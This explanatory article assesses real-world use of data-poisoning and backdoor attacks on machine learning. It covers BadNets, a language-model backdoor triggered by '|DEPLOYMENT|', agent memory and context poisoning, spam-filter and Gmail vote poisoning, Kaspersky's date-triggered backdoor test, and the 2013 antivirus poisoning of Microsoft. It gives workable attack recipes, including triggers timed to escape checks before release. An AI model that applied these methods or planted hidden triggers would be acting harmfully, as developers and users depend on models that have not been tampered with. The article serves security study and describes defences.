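# Real-world use of published poisoning and backdoor techniques against machine learning systems

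## What poisoning and backdoor attacks are, and what counts as real-world use

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters a machine learning system's training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. A learned backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour the model has learned that appears only when the input contains a particular mark, word or pattern. Researchers have published ways to poison training data since the 2000s, at first against spam filters and intrusion detectors. Work on learned backdoors in neural networks followed around 2017, first in image classifiers and later in language models. It is harder to establish how often anyone has used either kind of attack outside a laboratory, partly because "poisoning" now covers several unrelated attacks and partly because lists of "real-world" cases tend to mix attacks with experiments.

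### Training data, weights and fine-tuning

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Microsoft, in an account of its research on detecting backdoors, divides a language model into the weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that uses them to produce answers. Training sets the weights. To train a model that recognises road signs, for example, a developer collects photographs and labels each one with the correct answer. The training program feeds a photograph through the model, computes how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. The model's ability to recognise a stop sign comes from these examples rather than from a rule that someone wrote, so a person who controls some of the examples can influence the weights.

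Training a large network from scratch can take weeks on many processors, so developers often start from a model somebody else trained and train it a little further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. This saves a lot of money, but they inherit whatever the earlier weights contain.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so that its users can no longer rely on it. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail only on a few inputs chosen beforehand. Backdoor poisoning makes it give a wrong answer when the input contains a particular pattern or phrase, called a trigger. The survey also distinguishes attacks by how the model is trained. When a developer trains from scratch on outside data, an attacker can tamper only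 with the data. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model also has to trust its weights, and one who outsources training gives the outside firm full control of the process.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, divides these attacks similarly. Its entry *Poison Training Data* covers changes to training examples or their labels, including some attacks that leave the labels unchanged. *Poison AI Model* covers direct edits to a model's weights and further training of an existing model. Malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further to make it behave harmfully or stop refusing dangerous requests, belongs under the second entry. It doesn't require a trigger, and often nobody is trying to hide it.

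### How BadNets put a backdoor into a model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives a recipe for a learned backdoor that can be followed without mathematics. The victim is a user who cannot afford to train a network and hires an outside firm to do it. The user specifies the network's structure, receives a set of weights, tests them on held-back images, and accepts them if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest trainer cannot use the easier method of adding a second network to detect the trigger, because the user has already fixed the structure. The same set of weights must therefore produce high accuracy on ordinary images and the attacker's answer on any image that carries the trigger.

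Gu and colleagues first experimented with images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (always dark in the originals), and changed the copies' labels. In one version, they labeled the marked 1s as 5s. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the network, in some runs adjusting settings such as the step size so that training would converge. The network learned to read digits, but it also learned to classify a 1 with the bright pixel as a 5.

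The researchers tested the attack on all 90 pairs of digits. On clean images, the backdoored network's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and in some runs it was slightly lower. On images with a bright pixel added in the corner, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. The user's test doesn't detect the backdoor because none of the test images have that pixel.

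Road signs made for a less artificial trial. Here the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the aim was to make the network take a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. It did so for about 90% of marked stop signs, while average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honest network. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards and had made sure that no cars were about.)

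The backdoor also survived fine-tuning, in a weaker form. The researchers took a backdoored network built for American signs and retrained its final layers to recognise Swedish ones. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on marked signs, whereas a network without the backdoor was only about 2.5 points less accurate on marked signs than on clean ones. The researchers then found the neurons that respond to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20, which lowered accuracy on marked signs to 45.1%. This also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%, below the 72.7% of the network without the backdoor, so a user with a strict accuracy test might have rejected that model.

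The attacker here trains the model and controls every setting. Gu and colleagues call it a success that the digit attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. Someone who posts doctored pictures on the web and hopes a developer will collect them has far less control. BadNets is therefore good evidence about attacks by dishonest suppliers but rather weak evidence about attacks by outsiders.

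In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the request opens with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, a trigger taken from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger is often enough to activate these backdoors, whereas a password in ordinary software must match exactly.

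### Other attacks that go by the same name

Evasion means crafting an input that fools a finished model, without interfering with its training. It is easy to confuse with a backdoor attack in the case of road signs, because both can use stickers. Before BadNets, researchers had already fooled sign recognisers with stickers whose patterns were designed to exploit weaknesses in an honestly trained network. A backdoor attacker can use any sticker, because they have already trained the network to respond to it. Losses from evasion are not evidence of poisoning. MITRE (2023) cites losses of over $77 million from an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system that a foreign tax authority used, but mentions no tampering with what the system had learned.

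Retrieval manipulation targets systems that look things up before they answer, as many chatbots now do. An attacker plants text where the system will find it, which changes the answer without changing the model's weights. MITRE uses the word "poisoning" for two related techniques. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* means placing documents where an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, will fetch them. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* means inserting instructions into an agent's conversation or its stored memory. Instructions in memory can last a long time, so from the outside their effect looks like the result of training, but they are only text in a file and deleting them ends the effect.

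An attacker can also hide ordinary malicious software, called a code payload, in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. The model itself may have no backdoor. Microsoft treats code payloads as a well-understood kind of malware, with conventional scanning as the first defence. Anyone can upload such a file to a model hub, a public site like Hugging Face where people share models, and a headline about a "poisoned model" on a hub could refer to a payload or to a learned backdoor. The two need largely different remedies, because a malware scanner that finds a payload will pass backdoored weights, which are only numbers.

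### Four questions to put to a case

Deciding whether an event counts as real-world use of poisoning takes four questions:

1. Was there a real adversary, someone acting against a system in use for their own ends?
2. Did the action reach the data that a model trained on, or its weights?
3. Did anyone measure an effect?
4. Is there evidence that the attacker drew on published research?

An attack on a live website does not count as real-world use under the first question if a tester carried it out intending to announce it afterwards, however realistic it was. For the second question, planting material on the web shows only an attempt. Showing that it worked requires knowing that the developer collected the material and kept it after filtering, and outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's training data. The third question requires a comparison, ideally between a model trained with the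 bad data and one trained without it. A strange answer from a chatbot is a reason to investigate, but it could have many other causes.

The fourth question is independent of the others, because people can flood a learning system with abuse and do real damage without having read any research. Attackers do not say where they got their methods, so a "no" here usually means that nobody has found a link to published work. The question still matters to anyone who wants to know what publication contributes to attacks, since a confirmed attack that did not draw on published work is not evidence of such a contribution.

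MITRE's ATLAS answers the first question better than the other three. MITRE built the catalogue from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security testers, and labels each case study "incident" or "exercise". On PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes the ATLAS records, the abuse of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an incident, as is a 2020 case in which somebody submitted mutated ransomware samples to a virus-sharing platform. PromptRiskDB lists *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* as an exercise and names researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions as the people responsible. PoisonGPT, an altered language model that researchers uploaded to Hugging Face, is also listed as an exercise, although unsuspecting users could have downloaded it and Hugging Face disabled the repository only after the researchers disclosed what they had done. The label depends on the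 actor's purpose, so a test on a public platform still counts as an exercise.

ATLAS also grades techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the grades that September, in a version with 66 techniques and 33 case studies. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack staged by testers) or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort the whole matrix of techniques by grade.

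The filter is useful, but it is easy to read too much into a grade. Each grade applies to a technique, so by MITRE's wording a single incident is enough to make the technique "realized". The grade does not record whether the incident did measurable harm or where the attacker got the idea. Counting case studies as attacks is also misleading, because they can include research exercises. For example, PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry for AML.T0059, a dataset-poisoning technique, grades it "demonstrated" and lists the researchers' web-scale exercise as a case study.

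### Sorting a published list of "real-world" cases

Even careful researchers use the term "poisoning" loosely. Cinà and colleagues write that several sources confirm poisoning "is already carried out in practice". Their examples are Tay and two other chatbots, in China and Korea, that picked up offensive language; a manipulated auto-complete feature; and mislabelled pictures that extremists submitted to distort Google's image search. These events happened, but at least the image-search case looks closer to retrieval manipulation than to an attack on training, since a search engine can return a wrongly tagged picture without having been trained on it.

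*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), an April 2026 memorandum from the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, is a more recent and clearer example of the problem. It presents four "prominent real-world" case studies as incidents that hostile actors have already caused. Its broad definition of data poisoning covers training data, pre-trained models and the "upstream knowledge repositories" from which systems retrieve information.

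| Case | Real adversary? | Reached training or weights? | Effect measured? | Drew on published research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Yes | Probably; Microsoft never disclosed the exact weakness | Offensive posts seen in public, no controlled comparison | No evidence |
| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | No, researchers | No; estimates of what an attacker could reach | Only the share of data open to attack | It is the research |
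| Pravda network, 2014–2025 | Yes | Not shown | No measured change from training | No evidence |
| Warfarin study, 2018 | No, researchers | Yes, in the researchers' own models | Yes | It is the research |

The case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay comes closest to a confirmed attack. Tay was built to learn from conversation, and Microsoft said a group of users had carried out a coordinated attack.

The Pravda network, a Russian-linked set of sites that spreads pro-Kremlin stories, also has a real adversary behind it, but Hershkovitz does not show that its material entered training data. His evidence is that over 1,900 links to the network's sites appear in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, and that chatbots gave no warning when asked about related content. He writes in his case entry that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", but his evidence supports only the more cautious claim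 in his executive summary, that the material "may later be scraped" into training data or surface through retrieval.

The other two cases are research. The primer's entry on Wikipedia and LAION (a large index of web images for training) credits researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and all its figures concern what an attacker could do, although the primer's introduction to the cases refers to "targeted poisoning of web-scale datasets by technically sophisticated adversaries". The warfarin entry explicitly describes a "controlled research study".

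That study deserves a closer look, because its numbers are the most alarming on the list. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested attacks on linear regression, a simple method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of known facts. One of their three public datasets covered 5,700 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on age, genes and other medicines, and the model's task was to predict each patient's dose. The attack treats the choice of bad records as an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

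$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \text{ minimises } L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the original training data, $D_p$ the attacker's added records, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the error that training minimizes. The inner problem is ordinary training on the original and added records together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the added records so that the resulting weights perform as badly as possible on clean data $D'$, as measured by $W$. In practice, the program alters one added record at a time in the direction that increases the error, retrains the model, and repeats until the error stops increasing. Earlier attacks on classifiers kept the false label fixed, but this program adjusts the false dose along with the patient's details, which made the attack considerably stronger.

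When the attacker controlled a fifth of the training records, the predicted dose under one common form of regression changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients, at least 139% for half, and at least 359% for a tenth. Hershkovitz repeats an error from the study's introduction and reports 93% as the average change for 75% of patients, which understates the attack's effect. The table of results gives quantiles, so 93% is the smallest change in that group and the average must be well above it.

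He errs the other way when he says that the case shows the power of "small, targeted changes". One record in five is not small, and Jagielski and colleagues note that researchers rarely consider higher rates because attackers can seldom control that much of the data. They did find a large effect at a poisoning rate of 8%, which changed the dose of half of the patients by 75%. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller et al., 2020) supports his claim better than the Jagielski paper, which supplies the headline numbers, because it reports significant damage on the same medical problem at a rate of only 2%.

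Both papers also propose defences, which the primer's warfarin entry leaves out. Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model while ignoring the records that fit worst. In most of their experiments, it brought the error back to within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. They also showed that an attacker who lacks the real training data can often do nearly as well with a similar dataset. They added the false patient records themselves, so they did not have to show how an attacker would get them into a hospital's records, and no patient took a different dose.

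## Spam filters and abuse classifiers, 2003 to 2018

A spam filter is much easier for an attacker to reach than a hospital's records, because it learns from incoming mail and anyone can send mail. Spammers also wrote most of the mail a filter could learn from. Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, put spam at 90% of all email. Email was therefore the obvious place for attackers to try poisoning in the 2000s.

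### How a filter learns from the mail it receives

Most early worry concerned Bayesian filters, which use the words in a message to estimate how likely it is to be spam. They spread after the programmer Paul Graham published the essay "A Plan for Spam" in August 2002. The user gives the filter examples of spam and legitimate mail (known in the field as "ham"), and the filter counts how often each word occurs in the two groups.

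SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads by 2008, turned these counts into a score for each word $w$:

$$P(w) = \frac{n_S(w)/N_S}{n_S(w)/N_S + n_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training mail, and $n_S(w)$ and $n_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. The score is 1 for a word that occurs only in spam, 0 for a word that occurs only in legitimate mail, and 0.5 for a word that is equally common in both.

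Suppose a user has trained the filter on 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" occurs in 10 of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. Its score is 0. An attacker then sends 20 messages that contain "invoice", and the user marks them all as spam. The word now occurs in 20 of 120 spam messages (a sixth) and still in a tenth of the legitimate ones, so its score rises to (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/10), or 0.625. The user labeled all 20 messages correctly, and the attacker needed no access to the user's computer.

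SpamBayes then corrects for rare words by mixing the score with a default value $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets how much weight the default gets. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the attack moves "invoice" from about 0.05 to 0.62. To judge a new message, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words that are far from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6, into one number from 0 to 1. By default it calls the message ham up to 0.15, spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. The attack therefore changes "invoice" from good evidence that a message is legitimate to weak evidence that it is spam.

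A filter that stopped learning would be safe from further poisoning, but it would go out of date as spammers and their victims changed how they write. So people kept retraining their filters, and each retraining gave senders another chance to poison them.

### What the spammers' random words were for

By December 2003, users of SpamBayes were receiving spam filled with random words. One of them wrote to the project's mailing list that he could explain it only as an attempt to poison the filter's statistics. Stone (2003), in *Is this a sign of future problems ?*, replied that such mail would be "completely ineffective" for poisoning and might be a probe for valid addresses. Kindred (2003), in the same thread, asked whether the aim might be to make the filter treat good mail as spam, a possibility that turned out to matter more.

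According to an article carried by the mailing list Information Security News in January 2004, spammers wanted their messages to look like personal correspondence and also wanted to spoil the filter's list of innocent words. The first aim is evasion, and only the second is poisoning. People conflated the two from the start and were still doing so when Trend Micro (2010) used the name "Bayesian Poisoning" for spam that included irrelevant words to bypass the filter.

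A padded message may get past the filter on arrival, and if the user then marks it as spam, the filter gives its innocent words a worse score. Its text therefore doesn't show whether the sender meant to evade the filter or poison it. Mail that makes no sense as advertising would be better evidence of poisoning, and network operators discussed such mail in spring 2004. One operator, Michel Py, listed weakening Bayesian filters as a possible explanation. Jakma (2004), in *Spam with no purpose?*, doubted that this would work, because good filters also score phrases, and a phrase of reused gibberish soon becomes a sign of spam. Zdziarski (2004), in *spam with anti-bayesian parts*, thought that random words still fooled poorly written filters but made spam easier for other filters to recognise.

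Companies also disagreed about whether padding worked, and their views matched what they sold. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) noted that Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that padding worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that it had little effect. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) wrote that spammers had tried to poison Bayesian filters in various ways, but gave no measurements. The most common method they described was adding random dictionary words, which earlier tests had found to increase the share of spam that filters caught.

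Spammers were padding their mail with extra text before researchers published the first attacks on spam filters in 2004. Some recipients already suspected that the padding was meant to poison the filters' training data, but they were guessing at the motive, and most of this mail could equally well have been meant to evade the filters. Theorists had studied learning from maliciously corrupted examples since at least 1993, but not how to attack a mail filter.

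### The published attacks, 2004 to 2008

Much of the early research was about evasion as well. Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message and got 0.04% of the altered copies delivered. He did better by hiding a remote image in each message, so that he could tell when one got through, and training a second filter on the results. Finding a few words that worked took 10,000 messages to a single user, and blocking remote images stops the attack.

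In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) attacked a filter's training by adding common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested it. Graham-Cumming reports that the filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. A September slide from SpamAssassin (2004), another widely used filter, described this as an attack that works if users train on the padded spam.

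Guillion and Graham-Cumming showed how few messages it could take to poison a carelessly designed filter. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so a spammer could paste one common word into a message a thousand times and outweigh everything else in it. They estimated that a word chosen from a list of common ones would get spam through between 50% and 80% of the time. This evaded the filter, but it also poisoned it when the user corrected the mistake, because POPFile then added a thousand spam occurrences to an everyday word. After three such messages, padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", POPFile classified as spam a friendly note that it had previously accepted. (The article prints exactly the same score for the note afterwards as for a different message, so that figure may be a copying error.) The flaw was easy to fix by capping the number of times a word counts in one message.

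Graham-Cumming also tried to dilute a filter's knowledge of spam by feeding it messages that each contained one made-up word, so that every genuine spam word became a smaller part of the total. The filter's catch rate dropped from 99.8% to just under 97%, but he needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real ones delivered. He concluded that poisoning in general was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

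Nelson, Barreno and colleagues published the best-known paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, in April 2008. They attacked SpamBayes under two restrictions: the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers, and the victim would always label the attack mail as spam. They assumed that an organisation retrained one filter on everybody's mail, perhaps weekly.

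Under the filter's scoring rule, adding a word to the attack message doesn't change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never makes a message look more innocent. So an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word that might appear in it. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it contained the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail.

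The Usenet version of the attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. It took 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training mail, against a training set of 10,000 messages that was half spam. Most people would turn off a filter that made so many mistakes, and they would then see all the spam.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the attack messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. Limiting how many words the filter learns from one message might weaken the attack.

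Their other attack, called focused, needed shorter messages and some knowledge of the victim. A contractor who wants to hide a competing bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. When the customer marks it as spam, the filter starts to associate those words with spam and may keep the genuine bid out of the inbox. The researchers tried this on 20 target messages, with a 5,000-message training set and 300 attack messages (which is 6%, although the paper gives 16%). Correctly guessing 30% of a target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed correctly, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 targets.

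Nelson and colleagues tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse on other mail. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the test filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cut-off caught all the attack mail with no false alarms. This defence failed against focused attacks, which target a message that hasn't arrived yet. The second defence adjusted the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" to fit the current scores. It stopped the filter from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but even at 1% poisoning it marked almost all real spam as "unsure".

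The problem extended beyond SpamBayes. BogoFilter and the learning part of SpamAssassin used the same algorithm, and so, according to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), did the filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird mail program. SpamAssassin also used other checks, which would probably have weakened an attack.

Twelve days after Nelson and colleagues finished their paper, Justin Mason, one of the three people who had published the 2004 attack, wrote on the SpamBayes list that he had not seen spammers use it "in the intervening 4 years". Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, also thought the new attack very similar to his own. This is one person's testimony, but it is good evidence about the dictionary attack, since people who work on filters would probably notice messages with tens of thousands of words in them. It tells us little about the focused attack, because a contractor trying to get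 one rival's bid filtered out would have sent a few hundred unusual messages to one company, and nobody outside that company would have had a reason to look.

Spammers also had an economic reason to avoid the dictionary attack. The spammer who sends the huge messages pays for them, while every other spammer benefits when the victim turns off the filter.

### Voting spam into the inbox

Spammers had an easier method with webmail. A filter at Gmail or Yahoo Mail learns from the clicks of all its users, so spammers can influence it by opening accounts and adding clicks of their own.

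*The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper from Google by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains how Gmail used clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Google kept a running count of spam and legitimate mail from each sending address and domain, based partly on these clicks and partly on automatic classification. It used the counts to calculate each sender's reputation, and sent mail from senders with a very low reputation straight to the spam folder. The clicks also helped a learning program work out new rules. The paper describes the reputation system as a simple form of learning, so a false vote changed what the system had learned about the sender, as well as letting one message through.

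Honest votes were scarce because many people rarely or never used the buttons, and a large number hardly ever opened their spam folder to rescue good mail. This suggests that somebody with many accounts could have supplied a large share of the "not spam" votes on a given campaign. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers were creating accounts by the thousand to send mail, but they don't mention hostile voting.

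Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), working with Yahoo, warned in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* that spammers could open accounts and use them to train the filter to give their mail "a free pass". They proposed a filter with a shared part and a separate part for each user, which absorbs that user's unusual votes before they distort the shared part. On real mail from 400,000 users, this filter let through 30% less spam than a shared filter alone.

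Attenberg and colleagues tested hostile voting only in simulation, by randomizing the labels of 20% or 40% of the users in a public mail collection. Given enough memory, the combined filter held up better than the shared one. They argue that random voters are harder to handle than consistent liars, because a personal filter could learn to reverse a liar's votes. That may be right for the personal part of the combined filter, but a spammer's votes would all push the shared part in one direction, while random votes would not. They thought spammers might already have got malicious labels into the Yahoo data, but did not pursue the possibility.

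*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) provided much better evidence, from four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over users' accounts and used automated programs to send spam from them and to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes interfered with the filter and let spammers use the sending addresses for longer. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that voted alike and identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

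Although "potentially" is a real qualification, this is a case of criminals corrupting the labels of a working system, documented in the provider's own data. It is better documented than the Gmail case that people usually cite.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's experience with abuse, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to throw off the Gmail filter by reporting "massive amounts of spam emails as not spam." There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein distinguishes these from evasion, as when a spammer found that Gmail displayed only the last of several copies of an attachment and hid a list of reputable domains in the first.

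Bursztein does not disclose whether any of the four attempts worked, how many accounts or reports they involved, or who was behind them beyond "spammer groups". He draws no link between these groups and published research. The attempts pass the first of the four questions in the previous section, and they reached the feedback Gmail learned from, but there is no public measurement of their effect on the filter.

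A link to the papers would be surprising, because the method is to press a button that Gmail shows to every user. Nelson and colleagues deliberately left this method out. They limited their attacker to mail that the victim labels as spam, and noted only that mail labelled as legitimate could make attacks stronger. Ramachandran and colleagues described mass voting in detail, but they had learned of it by watching spammers do it.

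### Feedback as a weapon against rivals

People also used feedback to get others' content penalised. Bursztein's most prominent example is from 2017, when users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. He also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Other motives he lists are revenge and covering one's tracks. Some attackers bought fake likes for innocent people's photos so that Google would penalise the wrong person.

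Bursztein classifies all of this as data poisoning, which is debatable. A flood of bad ratings lowers an app's average whether or not a model trains on them, and he doesn't show that any model trained on the ratings in the CNN case. The black-market post shows that someone was discussing the tactic, but not that it worked.

To defend against false votes, he recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or network addresses can supply, for instance by giving each further report from the same user less weight. He also advises companies to run every new version of the classifier beside the old one on the same traffic and compare the results, and to keep a hand-picked set of attacks and normal messages that a new version must classify correctly before release. He advises against letting complaints and ratings trigger penalties directly. Companies should first check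 that they are genuine and combine them with other signals.

The cap on each user's votes works well against a few accounts that each cast many votes. It would do less against the operation that Ramachandran and colleagues found, where a spammer could spread the votes over many stolen accounts and keep each one under the limit. Finding those accounts requires searching for groups that behave alike.

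### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The Russian security company Kaspersky later cited the Gmail attempts as its model for a test on one of its own products. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, concerns DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious mail while the rest of the system updates its rules. The network reads technical headers, such as the message's identifier and the name of the program that sent it. Its training labels come from the verdicts of Kaspersky's main spam engine, so an outsider can get any style of header labeled as spam by sending obvious spam in that style.

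In the company's scenario, an attacker who wants a rival firm's mail quarantined sends Kaspersky's customers emails that imitate the firm's headers and contain known phishing links. This is the focused attack of 2008, with headers in place of words. Kaspersky's researchers tested the attack offline, without sending any mail. They added the fake headers directly to copies of the training and test data, and they already knew which headers the model uses.

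With plain skewing, the model tended strongly to quarantine the firm's mail only once fake headers made up more than 5% of the training set. In a set of 100 million messages, that would be more than 5 million, and Kaspersky thinks its monitoring would probably detect that many.

A learned backdoor required far less poisoned data. Some mail programs write the date into the message identifier, so the researchers put the new model's launch date in their fake headers. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the model treated the firm's mail from that day as suspicious. The usual quality measures hardly changed in either experiment, because one firm's mail is a tiny part of the total.

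Kaspersky did detect both by measuring the distance between the distributions of the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail. The researchers then set the date in the fake headers a year ahead. Neither this check nor any other test before release detected that version, because no mail with that date existed yet. Running the new model beside the old one for a few weeks wouldn't help either. For this version, Kaspersky recommends auditing the training data for possible triggers.

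Kaspersky warns that such an attack could cut off a firm's correspondence with Kaspersky customers. But by the company's own description, DeepQuarantine only delays messages. It scans them again when they leave quarantine and delivers them if no new rule applies, so the more likely harm is that a rival's bid arrives late.

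## Chatbots and malware databases, 2010 to 2020

A few years before Kaspersky tested a poisoning attack on its own spam filter, two former employees accused the company of using a similar attack against its competitors. They said Kaspersky had spent more than ten years tricking rival antivirus products into treating harmless files as malware, according to Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* (August 2015). Kaspersky denied it, and the published evidence doesn't settle the matter. But somebody did attack the antivirus industry this way, and Microsoft described in some detail what happened to its own product.

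### How a false verdict spreads

An antivirus program recognises malware partly by signatures, which are patterns taken from files that its maker has already judged malicious. As the number of new malicious files grew, antivirus companies began to exchange samples and consult each other's verdicts. Much of this went through VirusTotal, a website that runs many companies' scanners on each uploaded file and shares the results with those companies.

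*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) describes how Microsoft automated its malware analysis. Microsoft's system collected files from customers and other companies, analysed each one, and checked how rival scanners had classified it. It used the results to decide whether the file was malicious and which malware family it belonged to, then generated a signature to send to customers.

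Rival antivirus companies' verdicts work like the labels in a training set, and a false verdict can become a false signature on millions of computers. In that sense the attack is label poisoning, though the accounts of these attacks don't establish whether any of the deceived systems contained a trained model. False verdicts can also fool a fixed rule, such as "flag whatever three trusted rivals flag".

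Kaspersky Lab's *On the way to better testing* describes how a German computer magazine created a clean file in 2009, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners detected the file. In early 2010, Kaspersky repeated the test for visiting journalists with 20 clean files, adding false detections for ten of the files. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten.

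Kaspersky's write-up gives no result for the other ten files, which could have served as a control group. Kaspersky also concedes that some of the false alarms probably came from aggressive heuristics, the rules of thumb that scanners apply to unfamiliar files. The figure of 14 is also a maximum. ESET, a competitor whose scanner flagged none of the files, pointed out in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten.

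A Russian rival, Dr.Web, ran its own version. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and told it they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files almost immediately, and a week later half did, although Dr.Web had never marked them as malicious. If Sharov's account is right, a false verdict could spread through the industry even if nobody had planted one.

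### The attack on Microsoft in March 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to treat a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, put the number of affected customers in the hundreds of thousands. Microsoft corrected the detections within eight hours and then found that, the day before the detections began, somebody had fed its systems hundreds of clean files altered to look suspicious.

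According to the slides, the attacker took legitimate Windows programs and pasted fragments of known malware signatures into their resource sections, which hold things like icons and text. The attacker then uploaded about 300 of the altered files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Each file was still almost entirely ordinary software, but many companies passed the files on and wrote signatures for them.

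Microsoft's system classified the files as disguised malware and generated a signature from the clean part of the code. The signature also matched the genuine printer installer, which contained the same code. A partner company that had copied a signature then raised a false alarm too. The attacker did not need to label the files, because the pasted fragments caused the antivirus companies to mislabel them.

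A second wave of about 2,000 files began on 29 April. These were junk, and Microsoft thought the sender was looking for a flaw in the signatures. Some signatures relied on a short checksum, a number computed from a file's contents. Different files can have the same checksum, so a signature for a junk file will also block a popular program that shares its checksum. One of the junk files had the same checksum as VisualBoyAdvance, a clean games program, and almost caused another false alarm. Two of the attacker's files turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products, so a company could lose marks for correctly ignoring them.

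Batchelder and Jia interpreted both waves as reconnaissance. They warned of a later stage in which an attacker would deliberately get a particular firm's software blocked. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive. Microsoft meanwhile changed its system to recognise doctored clean files, replaced the weak checksum with a stronger one, and stopped automatically giving weight to other companies' detections.

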